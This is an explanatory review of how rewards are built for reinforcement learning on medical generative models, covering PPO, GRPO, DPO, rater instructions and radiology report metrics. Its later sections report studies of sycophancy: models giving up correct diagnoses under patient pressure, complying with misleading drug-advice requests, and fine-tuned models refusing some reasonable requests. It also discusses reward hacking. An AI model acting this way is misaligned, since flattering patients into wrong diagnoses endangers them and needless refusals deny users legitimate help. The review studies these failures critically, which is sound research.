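# Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback for medical generative models: how the rewards are built and what they optimise

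## How is a medical model trained on feedback?

Medical generative models are neural networks that write clinical text, such as answers to patients' questions, summaries of hospital notes, and reports on X-rays and CT scans. Most begin as general language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then adapt them to medicine in two stages. First, the model learns to reproduce text written by doctors or stronger models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

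Radiology took up the idea early, when Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a report-writing model with a reward for readability and clinical accuracy in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*. Later medical teams borrowed the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. More kinds of reward have appeared since then, and the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lists examples ranging from a right-or-wrong signal to evaluators that grade diagnostic accuracy, safety and coherence together.

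The reward, whatever its source, is a proxy, meaning a measurable score that stands in for what people want from a medical model, such as good answers or accurate reports. Developers use a proxy because nobody can measure good care many thousands of times during a training run. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not improve the answers or reports, or that make them worse.

### Imitation and its limit

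The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a prompt and an example output, gives a probability to each successive token of the example, and training pushes those probabilities up. The quantity to minimise is the average

(1/n) Σ −log p(wᵢ | prompt, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the example, wᵢ is the i-th of them, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ClinicalGPT*, trained a Chinese medical model this way on exam questions, consultations and hospital records. The examples need not come from doctors. The developers of *RASPER* (2026), a system that condenses discharge notes, had no human summaries to imitate and used ones that GPT-5.4 mini wrote.

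This loss gives every word the same weight, whatever its clinical importance. Suppose the reference says "no pneumothorax is seen" (a pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung). If the model gives "no" a probability of one half, the loss for that word is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss is the same if the model gives "seen" a probability of one half because "identified" would have done as well, even though only the doubt about "no" affects whether the report describes a collapsed lung. In a report of 100 tokens, either one changes the average loss by less than 0.01.

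*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. A radiologist's summary reported a pneumothorax and continuing fluid around both lungs. Compared with that summary, a machine summary containing "no pneumothorax" scored 0.77, while a correct summary in different words scored 0.44. ROUGE-L and the fine-tuning loss are different formulas, but neither measures factual correctness.

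The problem is worse for radiology reports because much of their wording is stock phrases. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that imitation therefore favours common sentences over rare findings such as a tumour or a fracture. Its model's F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of true findings that the report mentions, was 0.385 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.516 after reinforcement learning. This gain probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the first stage froze the language model and trained only the parts that handle the image, while the second updated everything. The same program also supplied the reward and did the final marking. A rival system in the same comparison reached 0.505 by supervised training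 alone. The *Astra* paper (2026), which describes a model that writes CT reports, nonetheless takes a similar view, that imitation captures the language of reports without fully optimising their diagnostic accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning has a second weakness, which is not specific to medicine. During training the model always continues from the reference's words, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, which has no clinical component, raised a factual F1 score on Stanford reports from 55.9 to 63.2. With a reward for factual correctness, the score reached 65.9. So some of the benefit seems to come from training the model on whole outputs that it generates, whatever the reward.

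Developers still begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, before they use reinforcement learning. *RASPER* notes that reinforcement learning from an unadapted model can be unstable, especially when outputs are long and rewards are noisy. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped supervised fine-tuning in one experiment. The resulting model was strong at mathematics, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. They restored supervised fine-tuning for their main model.

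### The training loop

After supervised fine-tuning, the model is called the policy, written π. Given an input x, it assigns each possible output y a probability π(y|x). Developers usually keep a frozen copy as the reference model, π_ref. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The policy samples outputs. In the chest X-ray work of Lu and colleagues it writes eight reports for each image.
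2. Something scores each output. Here a program called CheXbert reads 14 labels off the generated report and off the radiologist's, and the reward is the F1 between the two sets.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that outputs that scored better than expected become more probable and the others less so.
4. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model.

At no point does the policy receive a sentence to copy. It finds out only how well its own attempts scored.

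Step 2 needs a formula, and for a question such as "which of these two replies would a doctor rather give?" there is none. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the rating or preference a rater would give. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every ranking breaks up into preference pairs, two outputs for the same input with one marked as better, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model maps each output to a single number r, and its training minimises the preference loss

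−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r_better and r_worse are the scores of the preferred and the rejected output, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the better answer scores 1.0 and the worse one 0.0. Then σ(1.0) = 0.73, meaning that the reward model puts the chance of a rater preferring the first answer at 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

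Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward model's score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is safe. The score also depends on whose rankings the model was trained on. The roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When they were split into groups, reward models predicted the choices of people whose rankings were used in training with 72.4% accuracy, and those of people left out with 69.6%. Wang and colleagues applied the same loss to ranked answers to Chinese patients' questions.

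Steps 3 and 4 together pursue one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as expected reward minus β times KL:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and over outputs y that the policy samples. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same outputs, and it is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. If the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write a given report, the log ratio for that report is log 3, about 1.1, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.11 from its reward.

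Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In the exact solution of the objective, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β makes the policy favour high-reward answers more strongly. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.0, the best policy favours the first by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

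The penalty for moving away from the starting model is often weak. Guo and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), which describes a medical model, set it to 0.01. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes another medical model, dropped the penalty to avoid running a reference model and holding back the growth of the reward. Since the penalty is meant to hold back that growth, dropping it makes sense to the extent that one trusts the reward far from where the policy started.

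### Three algorithms

The objective does not specify how to use scores to update the model's weights. Judging whether an output scored better than expected requires an estimate of its expected score, and the two main reinforcement learning algorithms get this estimate from different sources.

*Conversation Forests* (2025) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as using a third network alongside the policy and the reward model. This network, the critic (or value network), estimates the reward an output will receive. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. A report that scores 0.6 has a positive advantage on a hard image where the critic estimated 0.4, and a negative one on an easy image where it estimated 0.8. PPO also clips each update, so once the probability of an output has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no further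 gain in that step.

The critic uses memory and can fail. Medical rewards are often a single number for a whole answer, and the critic must estimate each token's value from that number. This did not work in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), a project on clinical question answering, and the team switched to GRPO.

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, replaces the critic with a comparison. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same input, and the advantage of output i is

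Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four reports on one X-ray earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two reports more probable and the first two less.

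With this arithmetic, rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 give exactly the same four advantages, so the least bad of four poor reports is reinforced as strongly as the best of four decent ones. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 35.5% of groups when Lu and colleagues trained on all their data. Every token in a report also shares the report's advantage, so "there is" gets as much credit as "effusion". When Lu and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that most affect the diagnosis, F1 rose only slightly, from 0.507 to 0.516.

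DPO, direct preference optimisation, does away with both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, but the preference loss uses only the difference between the rewards of the two outputs in a pair, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The loss is then the same as before, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then at β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

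DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it takes little compute and is fairly stable. It has no separate reward model that could be biased, and only in this narrow sense is it free of reward-model bias, as *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The policy's own log-ratio still acts as a reward, and it can depend on the wrong words. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about a chest X-ray that differ only in whether they place a shadow in the left or the right lung. DPO uses the sum over all tokens, and nothing in that sum ties the reward to the word "left".

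The study compared how much reward three models, each trained with a different preference method, gave to the medical words in the same set of correct reports. The DPO model gave the most on 14.0% of reports, compared with the third expected by chance. The model trained with the study's own method, which rewards only the words that differ, gave the most on 59.0%. Because it rewards so few words, this method depended heavily on its KL penalty. Without the penalty, a measure of report accuracy fell by 22.28 points.

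GRPO has outperformed DPO in medical comparisons, though the two methods were not tested on quite equal terms. The QuarkMed developers scored candidate answers with the same reward for both algorithms, and GRPO did better on most dimensions, but DPO learned only from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. GRPO also did better in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, but DPO's rejected answers were wrong options drawn at random from exam questions, and GRPO training collapsed in every configuration on one of the three models.

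### Who judges, in what form, for which algorithm

The QuarkMed comparison was possible because the reward and the algorithm are separate choices. The common label "reinforcement learning from human feedback" obscures this by combining three questions: who or what gives the feedback, what form the feedback takes, and which algorithm uses it.

The feedback can come from people, another AI, an answer key or an automatic metric. Human feedback is the obvious choice in medicine, but it is expensive. Vahdati and colleagues write that the amount of radiologists' time it requires has so far prevented its widespread use in radiology. AI feedback is cheaper. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, had language models score answers for correctness, richness, logical consistency and diagnostic ability. In Constitutional AI, as the review *Transformer-Based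 Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, so the outcome depends on how good the principles are. AI feedback still relies on human judgement, but people write the instructions for judging instead of judging each answer, and the judging model introduces its own errors.

The form of feedback is separate from its source. A doctor or a language model can rank two answers, grade one from 1 to 7, or tick off criteria. Guo and colleagues had an AI judge compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough margin. Ouyang and colleagues collected the same form of judgement from people. Vahdati and colleagues classify a chest X-ray project as human feedback, although a language model compared the generated reports with radiologists'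 reports and no human chose between outputs.

Almost any reward can be combined with almost any training algorithm, and one model may go through several combinations. Baichuan-M2 used a version of GRPO in three stages, one with fixed rules, one with rubrics (checklists of weighted criteria) and one with multi-turn consultations. The source of the reward mostly determines what the policy optimises, and medical developers mainly use five sources.

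| Source of the reward | What it literally measures |
|---|---|
| Preference reward model | How strongly the raters it learned from, human or AI, would be expected to favour this output over another for the same input |
| Report metric | How closely the words or extracted findings of a generated report match those of the reference report |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches the stored one |
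| Rubric | The weighted share of a prompt's criteria that a judge, usually a language model, marks as met |
| Claim check | How many of the separate statements in an answer a judge finds supported by a chosen body of evidence |

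## How is a reward model learned from doctors' or an AI's preferences?

A preference reward model is trained on a rater's comparisons between answers, so it can learn only what made the rater choose one answer over another. The first medical systems of this kind date from 2023, and the best documented are chatbots for Chinese patients. These chatbots are long outdated as products, but their papers describe who rated the answers and, in some cases, what instructions the raters received.

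### Doctors as raters

For *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hired six medical postgraduates or practising physicians to rank 20,000 of the model's outputs. Half of the material came from the model's training data and half was new. The annotators worked independently, ranking four answers to each question, and another medical expert settled disagreements.

Their instructions listed nine qualities in descending order of importance: accuracy, safety, ethics, comprehension of the patient's question, clarity, initiative (asking the patient for missing information), coherence, consistency and a warm tone. If two qualities conflicted, the higher-ranked one took priority. A warm tone meant being friendly and enthusiastic and avoiding "cold or overly brief language".

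The ranking rules put accuracy first and warmth last, but the reward model's training data record only which answer won, not why. Suppose two answers give the same correct advice, one curtly and the other in a friendly paragraph. They tie on accuracy and safety, so the annotator picks the friendly one for its tone. Tone also decides the ranking when the annotator overlooks an error in one of the answers. If many pairs are decided this way, the reward model gets more training in distinguishing warm answers from cold ones than correct answers from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues do not report how often each rule decided a ranking.

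They built the reward model from the version of Zhongjing before supervised fine-tuning, because they thought chat training might interfere with judging, and then trained the policy with PPO. Ranking puts one answer first even when all four are wrong, so where all four seemed to contain errors, they replaced them by hand with replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't know".

Yang and colleagues compared Zhongjing with and without reinforcement learning. Medical experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged the other qualities. Safety and answer length improved most, while professionalism and fluency improved only a little. Length is a doubtful sign of how much information an answer holds, though the team treats it as one. The annotators had instructions to penalise brevity, so training on their rankings would lengthen the answers whether or not they contained more information. The gain in safety is more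 convincing because experts judged it, partly on 200 deliberately provocative queries. Zhongjing still trailed ChatGPT on safety.

ClinicalGPT was trained with a simpler version of the same method. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 questions from a Chinese medical forum, collected one ranked pair of answers for each, and used another 4,000 questions for PPO. They describe the raters only as "human labelers" and do not report their instructions. GPT-4 then compared ClinicalGPT with other models on 388 questions, judging accuracy, helpfulness and safety. It rated ClinicalGPT better than a general-purpose version of the same base model in 89.7% of cases, and better than ChatGLM-6B in 67.2%. These figures reflect all of the training, including imitation of several hundred thousand examples, so the contribution of the ranked pairs cannot be determined from them.

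### ChatGPT as rater

The developers of HuatuoGPT wanted to combine two styles of answer. Doctors' replies on Chinese websites contained real diagnoses and useful follow-up questions, but were often short and sometimes incoherent. ChatGPT's replies were patient and well laid out, but it avoided diagnosing and seldom asked anything. Zhang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate both, and then used ChatGPT as the rater:

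1. The model wrote several answers to a real patient's question.
2. ChatGPT received the conversation so far, two of the answers, and the real doctor's reply, labelled as the standard answer.
3. ChatGPT gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10.
4. The marked pairs trained a reward model, which then scored new answers during reinforcement learning.

Including the doctor's reply makes the rater's job easier, because checking an answer against a diagnosis takes less knowledge than making the diagnosis. This helps ChatGPT, which Zhang and colleagues considered weak at Chinese medicine. But the marks then depend on replies that doctors wrote in a hurry, so an answer that correctly goes beyond the doctor's may lose marks for being different.

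The paper gives two different lists of criteria for ChatGPT. The main text lists informativeness, coherence, human preferences and factual accuracy, while the prompt in the appendix lists accuracy, conciseness and similarity to the standard answer. The choice of list could change how the trained model writes, because informativeness favours longer answers and conciseness favours shorter ones.

Physicians who compared anonymised answers to 100 single questions preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT 52% of the time. In longer consultations, they preferred it in 29 out of 50 (58%). Either result could easily be due to chance. Against GPT-4, HuatuoGPT won 10.5% of the time.

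None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the AI feedback. Zhang and colleagues offer one sample dialogue to show its benefit, though a single dialogue proves little either way. In it, a patient reports small blisters on the hands and peeling fingertips. The model without reinforcement learning suggests eczema or contact dermatitis, mentions allergies to things like detergent, and gives advice without asking anything. The model with reinforcement learning behaves more like a doctor, as the team intended, and asks how long the symptoms have lasted and whether there is pain, fever or a history of allergy. But its medical content is worse, because it says the patient may have a type of eczema caused by a viral infection, and eczema is not a viral infection.

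A fourth chatbot, *IvyGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), followed HuatuoGPT closely. Its paper describes the same reward model in nearly the same words, except that people rather than ChatGPT scored the answers, though a reference to a "scoring LLM" leaves it unclear who gave the scores. As evidence, the developers report that IvyGPT's answers resembled doctors' answers more than ChatGPT's did (93.58 against 89.13 on a measure of word similarity) and that reinforcement learning made them longer. Like ROUGE-L, such a measure mostly reflects shared vocabulary, not factual correctness. As with Zhongjing, the developers treated longer answers as more informative.

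### A pathologist rates synthetic cells

Raters can also judge outputs one at a time, and the outputs can be images. *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by gradually removing noise, to generate images of single bone marrow cells. Such images could help hospitals share data and supply examples of rare diseases, but only if the cells are biologically correct. A cell can look realistic and still have the wrong nucleus for its type.

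The team trained the generator on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types, and held back another 512 for testing. A pathologist then marked each of 3,936 synthetic images as plausible or implausible. An image failed if it violated any of seven criteria, which included cell size, nucleus shape and cytoplasm colour. About 62% of the images failed. The pathologist did not record which criterion an image had failed, because that would have taken too long.

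With a verdict on each image instead of a ranking, the reward model could learn by squared error. It takes an image x and the intended cell type c, outputs a number Γ(x, c), and minimises

(y − Γ(x, c))²

where y is 1 if the pathologist called the image implausible and 0 otherwise. Scoring an implausible image at 0.8 costs 0.04, and scoring it at 0.1 costs 0.81. Unlike a score learned from ranked pairs, this one can stand alone, as an estimate of the chance that the pathologist would reject the image.

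The pathologist's labels mostly concern badly drawn cells, but a generator can also produce a well-drawn cell of the wrong type. Sun and colleagues therefore added real images, assigned each a random cell type, and set y to 1 whenever the type was wrong. With 16 types, about 15 in 16 of these real images became examples of implausible cells, without taking any of the pathologist's time.

The last step improved the generator by training it on its own synthetic images. Each image's loss was multiplied by its plausibility score, so an image that scored 0.9 counted nine times as much as one that scored 0.1. The generator also kept training on real images, which held it near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The published formulas contradict this weighting, because they define a high Γ as implausible and then give images with a high Γ more weight, which would teach the generator to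 draw bad cells. The results suggest that the code weighted the images correctly.

A pathologist judged 400 images from before this training and 400 from after, and the share rated plausible rose from 21% to 75%. It rose from 16% to 100% for basophils, a rare white blood cell, but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes. However, 38% of the same generator's images had passed in the first round of labelling, also before any training on the pathologist's feedback, and the drop to 21% is too large to be chance. Either the pathologist had become stricter or a different one did the judging. Sun and colleagues point out that this test repeats the task the reward model had learned, so it mainly shows that the generator now satisfies the pathologist.

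In a second test, the team trained a program to recognise cell types from synthetic images alone and tried it on the real images they had held back. This test did not depend on anyone's opinion of the synthetic images.

| Images used to train the recognition program | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.33 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback from a cell-type classifier | 63.47 |
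| Synthetic, pathologist's labels | 71.80 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels plus real images with random types | 75.80 |
| Real | 79.03 |

Using the pathologist's labels closed more than half of the gap between synthetic and real images, so the labels must have carried information about cells. The share of real images with a close synthetic counterpart also rose from 57% to 85%, which suggests that the synthetic images did not become more uniform, a common risk when a generator is optimised for a reward.

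This is better evidence than there is for any of the 2023 chatbots. The pathologist's instructions may be part of the reason, because all seven criteria concerned whether the cell was right rather than qualities like a warm tone.

### What else the rater's choice contains

Raters judge text by its style as well as its substance. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), a critique of training on feedback, cites an experiment outside medicine in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A reward model trained on such ratings would push a policy towards longer, more polished answers, even if they were somewhat less accurate.

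The preference that matters most in a consultation is raters' preference for agreement. It can make a model sycophantic, meaning that the model goes along with what the user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this in two stages. The reward model first learns the bias from raters, and training against that reward then magnifies it.

The formulas of the previous section show how strong the second stage can be. Suppose a patient has stated something false, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with it in 55% of comparisons. The preference loss turns this into a reward gap of 0.2, since σ(0.2) = 0.55. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, but a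 slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. The paper's proposed remedy is to look for the policy closest to the usual optimum that is no more sycophantic than the starting model.

There is some evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of human preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. The evidence that raters favour confident wording is weaker. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), for instance, builds a theory on the premise that raters often favour agreement and confidence over correctness, but does not measure whether they do.

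### Do the models accept false medical statements?

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to write misleading advice that treated one drug as if it were two, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. Although the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests.

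When the prompt allowed refusal and reminded the model to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason, so lack of knowledge was not the problem. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples also raised its refusals of similar requests about cancer drugs from 12 in 100 to 100 in 100. But the fine-tuned model carried out only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a fine-tuned Llama model only 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance, though the unnecessary refusals would frustrate people with ordinary questions.

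Those models are old now. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine others, including those behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Each model read one of 1,391 cases and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns on a different, wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms, so the model had no medical reason to change its answer.

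On average, the models adopted the patient's false diagnosis as their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the true one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of these harder cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Sometimes the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers had made up. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted this claim and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, but Google's older Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with further medical training, accepted it in 26.2%.

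Counting only the cases where a model adopted the patient's belief understates the harm, because many models switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Much of this behaviour therefore looks more like a retreat from disapproval than acceptance of the patient's theory. Some of the abandoned diagnoses were wrong, so lost accuracy is the clearest measure of harm. On exam-style cases with a close false diagnosis, every model lost between 11 and 32 percentage points of accuracy, and the two commercial models lost about 12 each.

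Models that read medical images have the same weakness. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites benchmarks in which user pressure or an appeal to authority led models to give answers that contradicted the image.

Chen and colleagues suggest preference training as an explanation for all this. But neither they nor Manoranjan and colleagues compared the same model before and after preference training, so how much it contributes in medicine remains unknown. The models in both studies had also gone through other kinds of training that reward doing what the user asks.

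*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) is the closest to a controlled experiment. The researchers rewrote several thousand chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four kinds of question, the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher than the original models', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Two models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors.

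The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives developers reason to check what happens to accuracy when they reward tone. It does not show that Zhongjing's warm-tone rule did harm, because the experiment used imitation, with no reward or raters, and Zhongjing's rules rank warmth last of nine.

### Expert raters or AI raters

Better raters might avoid some of these problems, but doctors' time is scarce, so studies are designed to use less of it. The pathologist gave only a yes or no, although a full checklist would have been more informative. Yang and colleagues had human experts evaluate Zhongjing's safety and used GPT-4 for the rest of the evaluation. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking by a language model costs a tenth as much as ranking by people. That estimate does not come from medicine, where the saving is probably larger because doctors charge more than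 ordinary annotators.

HuatuoGPT's method is the most attractive form of AI rating because doctors had already written replies, and ChatGPT only had to compare answers against them. But it needs a trustworthy reply for every question. Without one, the rater must rely on its own medical knowledge, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that language models can invent facts while ranking. An AI rater that learned from human preferences may also share people's preference for replies that are long or agree with the user, in which case using it in place of people would save money without removing the bias.

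Direct comparisons between expert and automatic feedback are rare. In the cell experiment, automatic feedback raised F1 by about 3 points, while the pathologist's labels raised it by about 11. But the automatic rater could only check whether a cell matched its type, so a modern model with all seven criteria in its instructions might do much better. A tenth of the pathologist's labels, fewer than 400 yes-or-no verdicts, was enough for a marked improvement, which suggests that collecting useful expert feedback can be practical.

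## How can an imaging report be scored for clinical accuracy?

Radiologists have already written reports for most images in a hospital's archive, so a program can compare a generated report with the radiologist's without taking up more of doctors' time. Deciding what to compare is harder. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software package that collects such scores, groups them into measures of wording, measures of clinical concepts, composites of the two, and language models that check for errors.

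A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the reference report reads: "There is a right pleural effusion. The heart is enlarged. There is no pneumothorax." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) A wrong-side report repeats this text but puts the effusion on the left, so a doctor relying on it might put a drain into the wrong side of the chest. A reworded report is correct: "A right pleural effusion is present. The heart is enlarged. No pneumothorax."

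### Scores for wording

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference. The version for single words and adjacent pairs is

BLEU-2 = BP · √(p₁ · p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the candidate's words that match and p₂ the share of its word pairs. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), with r and c the lengths of the reference and the candidate. In the wrong-side report, 13 of 14 words and 11 of 13 pairs match, which gives 0.89. In the reworded report, 11 of 12 words and 7 of 11 pairs match, and the brevity penalty is 0.85, so the score is only 0.65. BLEU-4, the more common version, also counts sequences of three and four words.

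BERTScore tries to be fairer to paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a vector that reflects its context, and the score pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report:

P = average over candidate words of the highest similarity to any reference word
R = average over reference words of the highest similarity to any candidate word
BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

The words "left" and "right" turn up in almost the same contexts, so their vectors are probably close, and swapping them would cost little.

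### Scores for findings and errors

CheXbert F1, the reward in the work of Lu and colleagues, ignores wording and compares findings. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, list the 14 labels. Twelve are findings such as an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and fracture, and the other two are "support devices" and "no finding". The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

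where TP counts the labels that both reports have, FP those only in the generated report, and FN those only in the reference. The reference in the example has two positive labels, pleural effusion and enlarged heart. The wrong-side report has the same two, so it scores a perfect 1. No label records the side. In the usual set-up a denied finding and an unmentioned one both count as negative, so leaving out "no pneumothorax" costs nothing either.

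RadGraph F1 keeps more detail. A trained network converts each report into a graph, whose nodes (entities) are body parts and observations and whose links (relations) show, for instance, that the effusion is located in the pleural space. The original score is

RadGraph F1 = ½ · (F1 of entities + F1 of relations)

The reference would probably yield six entities (right, pleural, effusion, heart, enlarged, and pneumothorax marked as absent) and three relations. The wrong-side report shares five of the entities and two of the relations, so it scores ½ · (0.83 + 0.67) = 0.75. RadGraph F1 therefore penalises the wrong side only as much as any other mismatched word. Later versions are stricter about what counts as a match. When Xu and colleagues scored the same model's reports with different versions, the scores ranged from 17.4 to 26.8 out of 100.

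RadCliQ is a composite, with weights chosen to predict how many errors radiologists would count. The first version, which the review *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes as a weighted sum of BLEU and RadGraph F1, was

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 · z(BLEU) − 0.526 · z(RadGraph F1)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a report's score exceeds the average. An average report thus has 1.64 predicted errors, and a report one standard deviation better on both scores has 0.56. A later version adds BERTScore and a similarity measure built on CheXbert. Since a lower RadCliQ is better, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, reversed its sign to use it as a reward.

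Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, gave the comparison to a language model. They had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of reports and trained a smaller model to imitate it. The model lists the findings that match and counts errors of six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference lacks, and a missing comparison. It also separates errors that could change a patient's care from those that could not, and only the significant ones enter the score:

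GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

The score is 0 if no findings match. For the wrong-side report, the model should count two matches and one location error, which gives 2/3. It might instead count the left effusion as a false finding and the right one as missed, which would give 2/4.

| Score | Wrong-side report | Reworded report |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
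| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |

GREEN gives the most sensible results here, but location is also its weakest category. Ostmeier and colleagues compared its error counts with the average of six radiologists. Its location counts were off by 0.21 errors per report, while individual radiologists' counts were off by 0.13 to 0.16. GREEN is also slow, taking about a second per report even in batches, compared with 0.015 seconds for a word-overlap score. It can favour long reports, because each extra matched finding reduces the effect of errors on the score. Hein and colleagues devised a correction for this bias.

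### Agreement with radiologists

The usual test of these scores is a dataset called ReXVal. It covers 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. The candidates are real reports on other patients, which the dataset's makers picked because they scored highly on one of four automatic measures. Researchers then calculate Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

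τ = (pairs of reports in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the score and the radiologists rank all the reports alike, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

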